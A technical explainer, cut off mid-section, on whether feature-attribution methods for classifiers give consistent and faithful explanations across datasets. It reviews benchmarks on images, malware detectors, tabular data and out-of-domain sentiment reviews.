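# Whether feature attributions for classifiers generalise across datasets, and how to test it

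## What a feature attribution is and what it means for one to generalise

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, an executable file as malicious or benign, or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. In machine learning, a training procedure fits the classifier to labelled examples, so nobody writes the rules by hand. The classifier works on features, measurable properties of the input such as the number of links in an email, the words in a review or the pixels of an image. It computes a score for each class, often a probability, and picks the class with the highest score.

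A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the classifier's output. A security analyst might want one to justify quarantining a file, and a developer might want one to check whether a model that does well in testing has learned anything about the task. A local attribution covers the output for one input, while a global attribution covers many inputs, often by averaging the sizes of the local scores. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) distinguish how important a feature is to a particular model from how informative it is in the data. These can differ because a classifier may ignore an informative feature or rely on an uninformative one.

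### From weights to Shapley values

A linear classifier is the easiest to explain. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, then adds the results and a constant. Suppose a spam filter has three features and a constant of −0.5, and classifies an email as spam when the total is above zero.

| Feature | Weight | Value in this email | Weight × value | Average value | Weight × (value − average) |
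|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.0 |
| Known sender (1 = yes) | −2.0 | 1 | −2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The products add up to 1.0, the constant brings the total down to 0.5, and the filter classifies the email as spam. The links contributed most to that classification, and the known sender counted against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) notes that practitioners routinely inspect such products when they debug linear models.

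Multiplying weight by value measures each feature from zero, which is often an odd starting point. If the average email has two exclamation marks, then two exclamation marks are no reason to suspect this one. The last column therefore measures each feature from its average. SHAP, the method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, does the same for a linear classifier with independent features. The average email scores −0.1, and adding the three contributions (1.6, 0.0 and −1.0) gives this email's score of 0.5. Lundberg and Lee give the constant as the starting point for the linear case, but the contributions add up to the email's score only if the starting point is the average score. The averages have to come from the reference data, which is the dataset from which an attribution method takes values for features it treats as missing.

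In most classifiers the effect of one feature depends on the others, so there is no single weight to read off. SHAP borrows a solution from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features. Start with no feature known, reveal them one at a time in some order, and note how much the expected output moves when feature $i$ appears. Repeat for every possible order and take the average:

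$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v_x(S\cup\{i\})-v_x(S)\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ is any group of them without $i$. The term $v_x(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. Software often estimates it by keeping the input's values for $S$ and drawing the rest from the reference data. The fraction is the share of feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 only if two conditions both hold, and neither holds anywhere in the reference data. For an input where both hold, whichever condition comes second moves the output from 0 to 1. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of ½.

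Lundberg and Lee show that, once the treatment of missing features is fixed, only one additive attribution has all three of the following properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the base value, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of groups $S$ doubles with each added feature, so SHAP software mostly approximates the scores to reduce computation.

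Three other methods are common in the literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the classifier on them, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies nearest the original. Gradient methods take the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input, and often multiply it by the feature's value, so they give zero wherever the output has flattened out. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies that average by how much the feature changes from the baseline to the real input.

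These methods can give different attributions even when none of them contains a mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1=1$, $x_2=3$. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

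### Faithfulness and plausibility

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier used, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use an imaginary system to show how much the two can differ. The system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because the sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

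Agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that an attribution is faithful to the model. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a doctor and a model can reach the same diagnosis in different ways, so a match with human judgement is evidence only that the attribution is plausible. Improving either plausibility or fidelity also does not reliably improve the other. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examined training methods that steer a model's explanations and found that gains in fidelity, measured by perturbing features, were smaller and less consistent than gains in plausibility.

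Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody can observe the classifier's "reasons" and compare them with the explanation. Researchers instead delete or alter features, in many different ways, and watch how the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that any two of three existing measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Two of these measures are sufficiency, the drop in score when only the highlighted words remain (small is good), and comprehensiveness, the drop when the highlighted words are removed (large is good).

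Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which word better explains a prediction. Suppose a made-up review contains "terrible", "awful" and "never", and a classifier gives it a score of 0.9 for negative. The score is 0.7 with "terrible", "awful" or both but without "never", 0.1 with "never" alone, and 0.9 with "never" and either of the others. Highlighting "terrible" gives a sufficiency of 0.2, which is the drop in score when only that word is kept, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is the drop when it is removed. Highlighting "never" gives 0.8 and 0.2. Since lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better, "terrible" wins on the first measure and "never" on the second. A claim that faithfulness rose or fell between two datasets therefore means little unless the same measure was used on both.

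### Four questions about generalising

Researchers usually check an attribution on in-domain data, which come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-domain data come from a different source. The question "Does the attribution generalise?" can mean at least four things, and answering it in one sense does not answer it in the others.

1. Does a method that scores well on one dataset score well on others?
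2. Does an explanation of a fixed classifier stay faithful on data from another source?
3. Do classifiers trained on different datasets for the same task rely on the same features?
4. Does the attribution for the same classifier and input change when the reference data change?

Question 1 is about choosing an attribution method. For example, a team that reads that SHAP won a benchmark on photographs may want to know whether to use it on network traffic. The result may not transfer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a controlled benchmark on tabular data, found no attribution method that was best in every regime it tested. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that judgements of faithfulness can also vary with the task and the model, because each judgement relies on a proxy with its own assumptions.

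Question 2 keeps the classifier fixed and changes the inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of the input space. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a method is faithful in general, since every explanation simplifies and someone will always find a counterexample. Out-of-domain data are one such region, often one the classifier was not trained on.

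Question 3 concerns what two classifiers learned, rather than how their predictions are explained. Accuracy does not show this. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its creators had assumed that a correct attribution would point at the background, but a model trained on it did well on the background alone, on the animal alone and on both together. Since a single dataset can leave open which features a model learns, two classifiers may differ merely because they come from separate training runs. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead addresses the question through performance, by training on all datasets but one and testing on the one left out.

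Question 4 changes the reference data but keeps the classifier and the input the same. If the average email in the reference data had four links instead of one, the three links in the example above would score −0.8 instead of 1.6. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) describes the same dependence on reference data for Windows files.

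Questions 3 and 4 are especially easy to mix up. Suppose someone trains one classifier on each of two datasets, explains each with its own training data as reference, and finds that the SHAP rankings differ. The classifiers may rely on different features, or they may be nearly identical and the difference in rankings may come entirely from the reference data. We cannot tell which from this comparison, because both the classifier and the reference data changed.

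### Why change may be correct and stability may mislead

A classifier's global attribution can change between datasets and be correct on both. Consider a spam filter that first checks for an attachment, then classifies emails with attachments by file type and all others by their links. On a dataset from an accounts department, where nearly every email has an attachment, a faithful global attribution ranks file type highest. On a dataset of newsletters, where few emails have one, it ranks links highest. An attribution that ranked the same feature highest on both datasets would be wrong on at least one of them.

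Stability has the opposite problem, usually because of a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in one dataset because of how the data were collected, not because of the thing to be detected. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) train a network to tell stars from moons on images in which stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images with the same layout but no better than random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned position. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all solve the original task, so no test on data from the same source can show which one the network uses. They also describe a real pneumonia detector that identified which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the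 hospital's pneumonia rate.

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity in 20 newsgroups, a standard collection of online discussions. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on a new set of web pages about the two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. LIME showed that the classifier relied on shortcuts such as the word "Posting", which comes from the message headers. That word appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class. When they removed many such features and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroups and rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

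Any fresh sample of those newsgroups would contain "Posting" at about the same rate, so the attribution would probably repeat from sample to sample. It would also be faithful, because the classifier did use the word. It misleads only when someone reads it as a finding about how atheists write. Readers can check its plausibility because they can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. Few readers could make the same check for one bar in a histogram of the bytes in a file.

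Attribution methods may also miss part of a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues took photographs of birds, assigned the labels at random, and then added an artefact, such as a watermark or a blur, to every image in one class. Only the artefact predicted the label, so a classifier with near-perfect accuracy had to be using it, and attribution methods should have placed nearly all of their attribution on the altered region. None of the five methods they tried did so consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution in the region on average when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected if attribution were scattered at random.

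An attribution can be stable because it barely depends on the classifier. Gevaert and colleagues describe a check in which the tester randomises a network's parameters layer by layer. If the attribution map stays the same, it did not depend on what the network had learned.

### Measuring agreement and performance

Judging whether two attributions agree requires a measure of agreement, and the raw scores are a poor basis for one. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-four thought that values from different methods were not directly comparable. Twenty-one called the set of top features the most critical information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten.

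Top-k overlap follows that habit. It is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two attributions have in common, where the ranking usually goes by the size of the score and ignores its sign. Spearman rank correlation compares the whole order. With $n$ features, no ties, and $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

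It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse, and random orders average 0.

The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that, in a ranking of ten features, the first two swap places with the third and fourth. Each of the four moves by two ranks, so the squared differences add up to 16 and $\rho$ is 0.90, but the top-2 overlap is 0. With thousands of features, $\rho$ can be low even if the top ten match, because most features may have attributions close to zero and the order among them is noise. Overlap also needs a random baseline. Two random rankings of $n$ features share $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, so an overlap of one half is far better than chance for the top ten of 1,000 features but no better than chance for the top ten of 20. If features are ranked by size alone, neither measure detects when a feature counts towards a class in one attribution and against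 it in the other, which 19 of the 25 interviewees regarded as a disagreement.

Studies across datasets also report how well the classifier performs, often as macro-F1. For each class, precision ($P$) is the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall ($R$) is the share of the class's members that the classifier identifies. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, and macro-F1 is the average of F1 over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On a set of 950 benign and 50 malicious files, a detector that labels every file benign has 95% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.49. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found a second formula in use under the same name, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The two formulas can give results that differ by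 as much as 0.5, and Opitz and Burst recommend averaging the per-class F1 scores.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that macro-F1 changes with the mix of classes even when the classifier handles each class exactly as before. This weakness matters when datasets differ. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 90% of malicious files and 90% of benign ones. On 500 files of each kind, its macro-F1 is 0.90. On 950 benign and 50 malicious files, it raises 95 false alarms and detects 45 malicious files, so its precision on malware falls to 0.32 and its macro-F1 to 0.71. Macro recall, the average of recall over the classes, is 0.90 in both cases.

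## Whether the best explanation method on one dataset is best on another

Choosing an attribution method because it ranked first in someone else's comparison makes sense only if rankings carry over between datasets. Comparisons on images, security data and tabular data suggest that rankings mostly carry over when the data are similar and the classifiers have a similar design. Rankings often change when the data or the classifiers differ a lot, and few researchers have designed their comparisons to separate the effect of the data from that of the classifier.

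### Deletion and insertion

Most of the comparisons use some version of deletion, which tests whether the highest-ranked features actually matter to the classifier:

1. Rank the input's features by attribution.
2. Replace the top feature with a neutral value, such as a grey pixel, and run the classifier again.
3. Record the new score for the class that the classifier first predicted.
4. Replace the top two features, then the top three, and so on, and record the score each time.
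5. Average the recorded scores.

If $m_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, $x_k$ is the input without its $k$ highest-ranked features, and $L$ is the number of steps, the result is

$$\text{Deletion}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}m_c(x_k)$$

A low result is good, because the score should fall quickly once the features the classifier used are removed. Insertion instead starts from a blank input and adds the highest-ranked features first, so a high average is good.

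Suppose three pixels contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a score of 10, and a blank image scores 0. Deleting the pixels from largest contribution to smallest leaves scores of 4, 1 and 0, which average 1.7. The reverse order leaves 9, 6 and 0, which average 5, and a random order averages 3.3. Inserting the pixels into a blank image from largest contribution to smallest gives 6, 9 and 10, which average 8.3, compared with 6.7 for a random order.

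The result depends on the neutral value. Gevaert and colleagues considered three for images: the dataset's average pixel, random noise, and a blur of the neighbouring pixels. An average pixel removes little if the original was already close to average, and a blur may leave the information in place. Constant or random pixels can produce images unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's output on those may be arbitrary, so they deleted at most 15% of the pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, deletion scores with average pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with those that used noise, but for insertion the correlation was only 0.54. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods under both tests is highly sensitive to this choice. Two datasets can therefore produce different rankings partly because the same neutral value suits one better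 than the other. For example, black is background in a scan of a white digit on black, but may be part of the object in a photograph.

### Images of different sizes

Gevaert and colleagues applied 14 attribution methods to classifiers for eight image datasets, and scored the attributions on 256 correctly classified images from each.

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) | Small convolutional network |
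| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs), SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet20 |
| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet and Caltech-256 (objects), Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet18 |

Many of the methods are based on the gradient, including the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images from the training data. SmoothGrad and VarGrad take the mean and the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, while Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation pass back only positive gradients. GradCAM builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the result of Guided Backpropagation. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference image, and DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images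 to approximate Shapley values. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any classifier, only need to run the classifier on altered copies of the image.

Gevaert and colleagues used other metrics besides deletion and insertion. One counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. Another removes random groups of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of their attributions. A third measures how much the attribution changes after a tiny change to the image. On the large images, they also added a small pattern designed to change the prediction and checked whether the attribution highlighted it.

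On MNIST and FashionMNIST, most methods beat a random attribution on nearly every metric. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, GradCAM and KernelSHAP did better on some metrics, while DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Expected Gradients did better on others. The same split appeared on all three datasets of large images. On SVHN, however, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients beat the random attribution on every metric. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the split arises because GradCAM and KernelSHAP highlight whole regions, while the other three highlight individual pixels.

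They also compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT image by image. DeepSHAP has the stronger theoretical justification but takes much more computation. On ImageNet, it outscored DeepLIFT on 60–80% of images for most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT did better on most images for almost all metrics. A developer who chose DeepSHAP because of the ImageNet result would have used more computation to get slightly worse attributions on MNIST.

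This reversal shows that a ranking can fail to carry over to another dataset, but the images may not be the cause, because the networks also differed. The MNIST classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers, and the ImageNet classifier was a ResNet18. SVHN and the two CIFAR datasets make a fairer comparison because they had the same image size and network design, and their results still differed. DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT also had very similar scores on all the datasets, so a change in which one wins more often is weak evidence that a good method on one dataset will be a bad one on another.

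Rankings varied from image to image even within a dataset. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if a metric ranks the methods identically on every image and 0 if the rankings agree no better than chance. Alpha was low for most metrics, so the method that is best on average for a dataset may not be best for a particular image. They recommend running a small benchmark on one's own data, first comparing the methods with a random attribution and then comparing the most promising ones with each other.

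### Why a larger benchmark found more agreement

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, came close to the opposite conclusion. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and nine datasets: three of images, three of volumes such as medical scans, and three of point clouds, which represent a 3D shape as a set of points. Within each kind, they used the same three network designs on every dataset, so they could change the data without changing the design.

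The study found only minimal differences in how explanation methods ranked across datasets of the same kind. It concludes that a method chosen on one dataset can transfer well to others if they are not too different in size and character. Rankings also mostly held across network designs. The main exceptions were GradCAM and its relatives, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total the same.

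The rankings changed substantially between kinds of data. LIME's median rank on the faithfulness metrics was 16th of 17 methods on images, 9th of 17 on volumes and 6th of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice because it ranked consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness, but its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was 8.0, worse than LIME's 5.2.

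LATEC and the earlier image study by Gevaert and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. LATEC has no images as small as MNIST's, and Gevaert and colleagues also found few differences among their three datasets of large images. LATEC ranks 17 methods, so its ranking would barely change if two adjacent methods, such as DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, swapped places.

Klein and colleagues did, however, tune LATEC's metrics separately for each dataset, because a single setting might have given scores too similar to distinguish the methods. For example, the insertion metric starts from a blurred image, and they set the blur strength to 5 on ImageNet, 40 on the RESISC45 aerial photographs and 120 on retinal scans. They finished tuning before analysing the rankings, which limits the risk of choosing settings to fit the conclusion. Using the ImageNet settings on retinal scans might produce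 less agreement.

Metrics meant to measure the same quality also disagreed with each other. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the metrics agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases on images. They disagreed by a similar amount across datasets. One metric can therefore rank the same method first on two datasets while a second metric ranks it in the middle on both.

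### Four security systems

Malware data is very different from photographs, so the image results are a poor guide for security analysts. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four published detection systems and trained each on its own dataset. Each did reasonably well on held-out data from the same source.

| System | What it detects | Input | Dataset | Network | F1 |
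|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | Android malware | Permissions, suspicious calls, network addresses | 129,013 apps | Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.925 |
| Mimicus+ | Malicious PDF files | 135 document properties | 10,000 files, half malicious | Two hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.994 |
| DAMD | Android malware | Raw bytecode instructions | 2,123 apps, 1,260 malicious | Convolutional | 0.953 |
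| VulDeePecker | Vulnerabilities in C and C++ code | 50 code tokens | 39,757 snippets, 10,444 vulnerable | Recurrent | 0.819 |

They tested six attribution methods. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP need access to the network's parameters, while LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA only need to query it. LEMNA was designed for security and approximates the classifier with a mixture of linear models, whereas LIME uses a single linear model.

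Their first criterion, descriptive accuracy, is a deletion test that measures the score for the original class after removing the $k$ most relevant features. Removal meant setting a feature to zero for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, replacing an instruction with one that does nothing for DAMD, and replacing a token with a vector of zeros for VulDeePecker. The table gives the area under the curve of this score against $k$, where lower is better.

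| System | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.446 | 0.474 | 0.472 | 0.580 | 0.656 | 0.891 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.206 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.257 | 0.405 | 0.565 |
| DAMD | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.858 | 0.919 | 0.983 | 0.966 |
| VulDeePecker | 0.574 | 0.625 | 0.856 | 0.571 | 0.764 | 0.869 |

Warnecke and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the best method on all four datasets, although LIME was ahead by 0.003 on VulDeePecker. Integrated Gradients and LRP ranked in the top three on all of them, and SHAP came last on every system except DAMD, where LEMNA was slightly worse. The plain gradient nearly matched Integrated Gradients on Drebin+ and Mimicus+ but fell far behind on the other two systems.

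Spearman's correlation between the method rankings is 0.89 for Drebin+ and DAMD, but only 0.43 for Drebin+ and VulDeePecker. With six methods, two random rankings would correlate at 0.43 or more about one time in five, so the study is too small to show that the VulDeePecker ranking resembles the others. It does show that the same method can rank near the top on several systems.

Sparsity measures how few features an analyst has to read. Warnecke and colleagues scaled each explanation to run from −1 to 1, then measured the share of features within a given distance of zero as that distance grew. Integrated Gradients was the sparsest method on every system, with areas under the resulting curve from 0.839 to 0.999, and LRP and plain gradients always took the next two places. A sparse explanation can still be wrong, since a method could give all its relevance to a few meaningless features.

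Completeness requires a method to produce a usable explanation for every input. Methods that query the classifier with altered copies of an input have trouble with this in malware detection. They need some of the copies to change class, but an app with many harmless features stays benign whichever ones the method removes. SHAP gave one benign app an explanation of all zeros. If at least 5% of the copies must change class, such methods cannot properly explain 66.3% of samples for Drebin+, 44.9% for DAMD, 14.2% for Mimicus+ and 7.1% for VulDeePecker. These figures are rough, because the share of benign Drebin+ apps that pass the 5% test appears as 24.2%, 31% and 32.6% in different parts of the paper.

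Stability in this study is the top-$k$ overlap between repeated runs on the same input, where $k$ is 10 for most systems and 50 for DAMD. The three methods that use the network's parameters give the same result on every run, so they score 1.

| System | LIME | LEMNA | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 0.480 | 0.421 | 0.257 |
| Mimicus+ | 0.446 | 0.304 | 0.411 |
| DAMD | 0.040 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
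| VulDeePecker | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.440 |

LIME was the most stable of these three on every system, but more than half of its top features changed from one run to the next. Stability was worse on DAMD because its inputs can have over half a million features, and LIME and LEMNA used only 500 altered copies. This instability can be mistaken for a difference between datasets. If SHAP's top ten features for malware from two sources overlap by 0.3, two runs on one file could have differed as much.

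A method is efficient if it does not delay an expert's normal work. Gradients and LRP were the fastest on all four systems, at 0.03 seconds or less per sample. LEMNA took 2.6 seconds per sample on Mimicus+ but 690 seconds on DAMD. LIME was faster than Integrated Gradients on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker, though the timing excludes making and classifying the altered copies of each sample.

The last criterion, robustness, is whether a method prevents an attacker from separating the explanation from the prediction, for example by changing a file so that the explanation looks harmless but the prediction stays the same. Warnecke and colleagues reviewed published attacks, most of them on images, rather than running their own. They rated all six methods as weak, so there is no ranking to compare across systems.

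The systems differed in data, task and classifier, so we can't tell why a ranking changed from one to another. Drebin+ and Mimicus+ have the most similar networks and rankings. Drebin+ and DAMD both detect Android malware, yet the plain gradient did well on one and poorly on the other. This suggests that the form of the input or the design of the network affects the ranking more than the task does, but two pairs of systems are too few to be sure.

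Changing the network alone can also change the explanation. Warnecke and colleagues trained new networks to imitate the predictions of Drebin+ and Mimicus+, then used LRP to explain both the originals and the imitations. Each pair's top ten features overlapped by about 0.7 for Drebin+ and about 0.55 for Mimicus+.

Warnecke and colleagues also found that all four classifiers relied partly on features unrelated to security, such as the number of US-letter-sized boxes in a PDF. An attribution that highlights such features may still be faithful to the classifier, as with "Posting" in the newsgroups. The PDF detector also relied heavily on the presence of JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files but only 6% of the benign ones. The researchers point out that an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding JavaScript.

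### What average rankings hide

Warnecke and colleagues average descriptive accuracy over the four systems and get 0.582 for LIME and 0.600 for plain gradients, where lower is better. LIME is slightly better on average, but only because of VulDeePecker; gradients beat it on the other three systems. Benchmarks with many datasets have the same problem when they publish only averages, because readers can't see which method is best on each dataset.

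Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, built a benchmark from seven real tabular datasets on lending, income, health and criminal justice, plus a synthetic one. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, keeping the two designs the same throughout, which makes their comparison cleaner than the one on security systems. They then compared six attribution methods and a random baseline on up to 1,000 test rows per dataset. They published separate tables for each dataset but mostly summarised the results as averages.

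The separate tables show that some rankings held across datasets and others did not. One metric perturbs the features that an attribution ranks as important and measures how much the predicted probability changes, so higher is better. With logistic regression on HELOC, a credit dataset, LIME and plain gradients both scored 0.076, SHAP 0.045 and the random baseline 0.039. The order was nearly the same on Adult Income, where LIME scored 0.126, gradients 0.124, SHAP 0.062 and random 0.043. On a stability metric where lower is better, SHAP scored better than LIME on the synthetic data (11.69 against 12.17) but worse on German Credit (13.88 against 11.34).

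SHAP may score low on the first metric because of how the metric perturbs features. If the perturbation adds noise to a feature's current value, the effect on a linear model's output depends only on the feature's weight. SHAP multiplies the weight by the feature's distance from its average, so even a feature with a large weight gets an attribution of zero in a row where its value is average. A metric that replaced each feature with its average would suit SHAP much better. The ranking of methods may therefore look consistent across datasets partly because the metric favours the same methods on each one.

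A different test on Adult found little difference between methods. *AGOP-IxG* used remove-and-retrain, which deletes the features with the highest global attribution, trains a new model on the rest, and measures how far accuracy falls. The five methods scored between 0.3940 and 0.4005 on Adult and between 0.3743 and 0.3834 on a credit dataset, with overlapping confidence intervals for neighbouring methods. Changing dataset hardly matters if all the methods are about equally good, but this test may be too coarse to detect differences between local attributions, because it averages them first. Gevaert and colleagues had left it out of their study because a retrained model can switch to other features, so the test no longer measures what the original model used.

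*VARSHAP* (2025), which introduced a variant of SHAP, still ranked methods by their median scores over all combinations of model and dataset, using a framework based on LATEC. KernelSHAP ranked near the top, whereas its median faithfulness rank on LATEC's images was 15th of 17. *VARSHAP* compared only methods that do not need access to the model's parameters, so KernelSHAP had fewer and weaker competitors. A reader who saw only the two rankings could easily mistake the effect of weaker competition for a difference between datasets.

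Software for comparing explanation methods on one's own dataset is easier to find than evidence that someone else's results will transfer to it. Agarwal and colleagues describe Quantus, a widely used package, as a library of metrics rather than a benchmark. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar toolkit for tabular data and images.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) proposes that benchmarks publish variation as well as averages. For a model $M$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attribution methods, it suggests reporting

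$$\sigma^2_{\text{method}}(M)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bigl(S_{M,a}-\bar S_M\bigr)^2$$

where $S_{M,a}$ is the model's stability score under method $a$ and $\bar S_M$ is the average over methods. This measures how much the result depends on the method, but the same formula could measure how much a method's rank depends on the dataset if the sum ran over datasets instead. That would need no new experiments on images, since Klein and colleagues have already released all 378,000 of LATEC's individual scores.

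## Sentiment classifiers explained on reviews from another source

Classifiers in use often receive text unlike the text they learned from. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested whether explanations of a fixed classifier stay faithful on such text. Faithfulness scores often rose, although the researchers had expected faithfulness to fall along with accuracy. Scores also often rose for explanations that ranked words at random.

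### Six datasets of reviews

Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to classify the sentiment of reviews. They trained a separate classifier on each of six datasets and repeated the training with five random seeds.

| Dataset | Reviews of | Classes | Training reviews | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Films, in single sentences | 2 | 6,920 | 17 |
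| IMDB | Films | 2 | 20,000 | 241 |
| Yelp | Restaurants | 2 | 476,000 | 154 |
| AmazDigiMu | Digital music | 3 | 122,552 | 38 |
| AmazPantry | Groceries | 3 | 99,423 | 24 |
| AmazInstr | Musical instruments | 3 | 167,145 | 66 |

The first three datasets form one group and the Amazon datasets another. Each classifier was tested without retraining on its own test set and the other two test sets in its group, which gives 12 out-of-domain pairs.

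They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, DeepLift, gradient times input, plain attention and scaled attention. Plain attention uses BERT's attention weights, which determine how it combines information from different words, as the attributions. Scaled attention multiplies each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight. They used a random ranking of the words as the baseline.

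### Normalised sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full review, $p(R)$ the probability when only the highlighted words $R$ remain, and $p(x\setminus R)$ the probability when those words are masked. Let $p(0)$ be the probability on a blank input. Chrysostomou and Aletras reversed sufficiency so that higher is better, then rescaled both measures by the effect of blanking the whole review:

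$$\text{Suff}(R)=1-\max\bigl(0,\;p(x)-p(R)\bigr)$$

$$\text{NormSuff}=\frac{\text{Suff}(R)-\text{Suff}(0)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}\qquad \text{NormComp}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;p(x)-p(x\setminus R)\bigr)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}$$

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive and a blank input 0.5. The denominator is then 0.4, and the blank input's sufficiency is 0.6. If the highlighted words alone get 0.8, $\text{Suff}(R)$ is 0.9 and normalised sufficiency is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.75. If the review without them gets 0.7, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so masking the highlighted words causes half the drop that blanking everything would. The published scores average the results for the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

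### Random explanations scored higher too

DeepLift's comprehensiveness for the Yelp-trained classifier was higher on both unfamiliar datasets than on Yelp. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Test set | DeepLift | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

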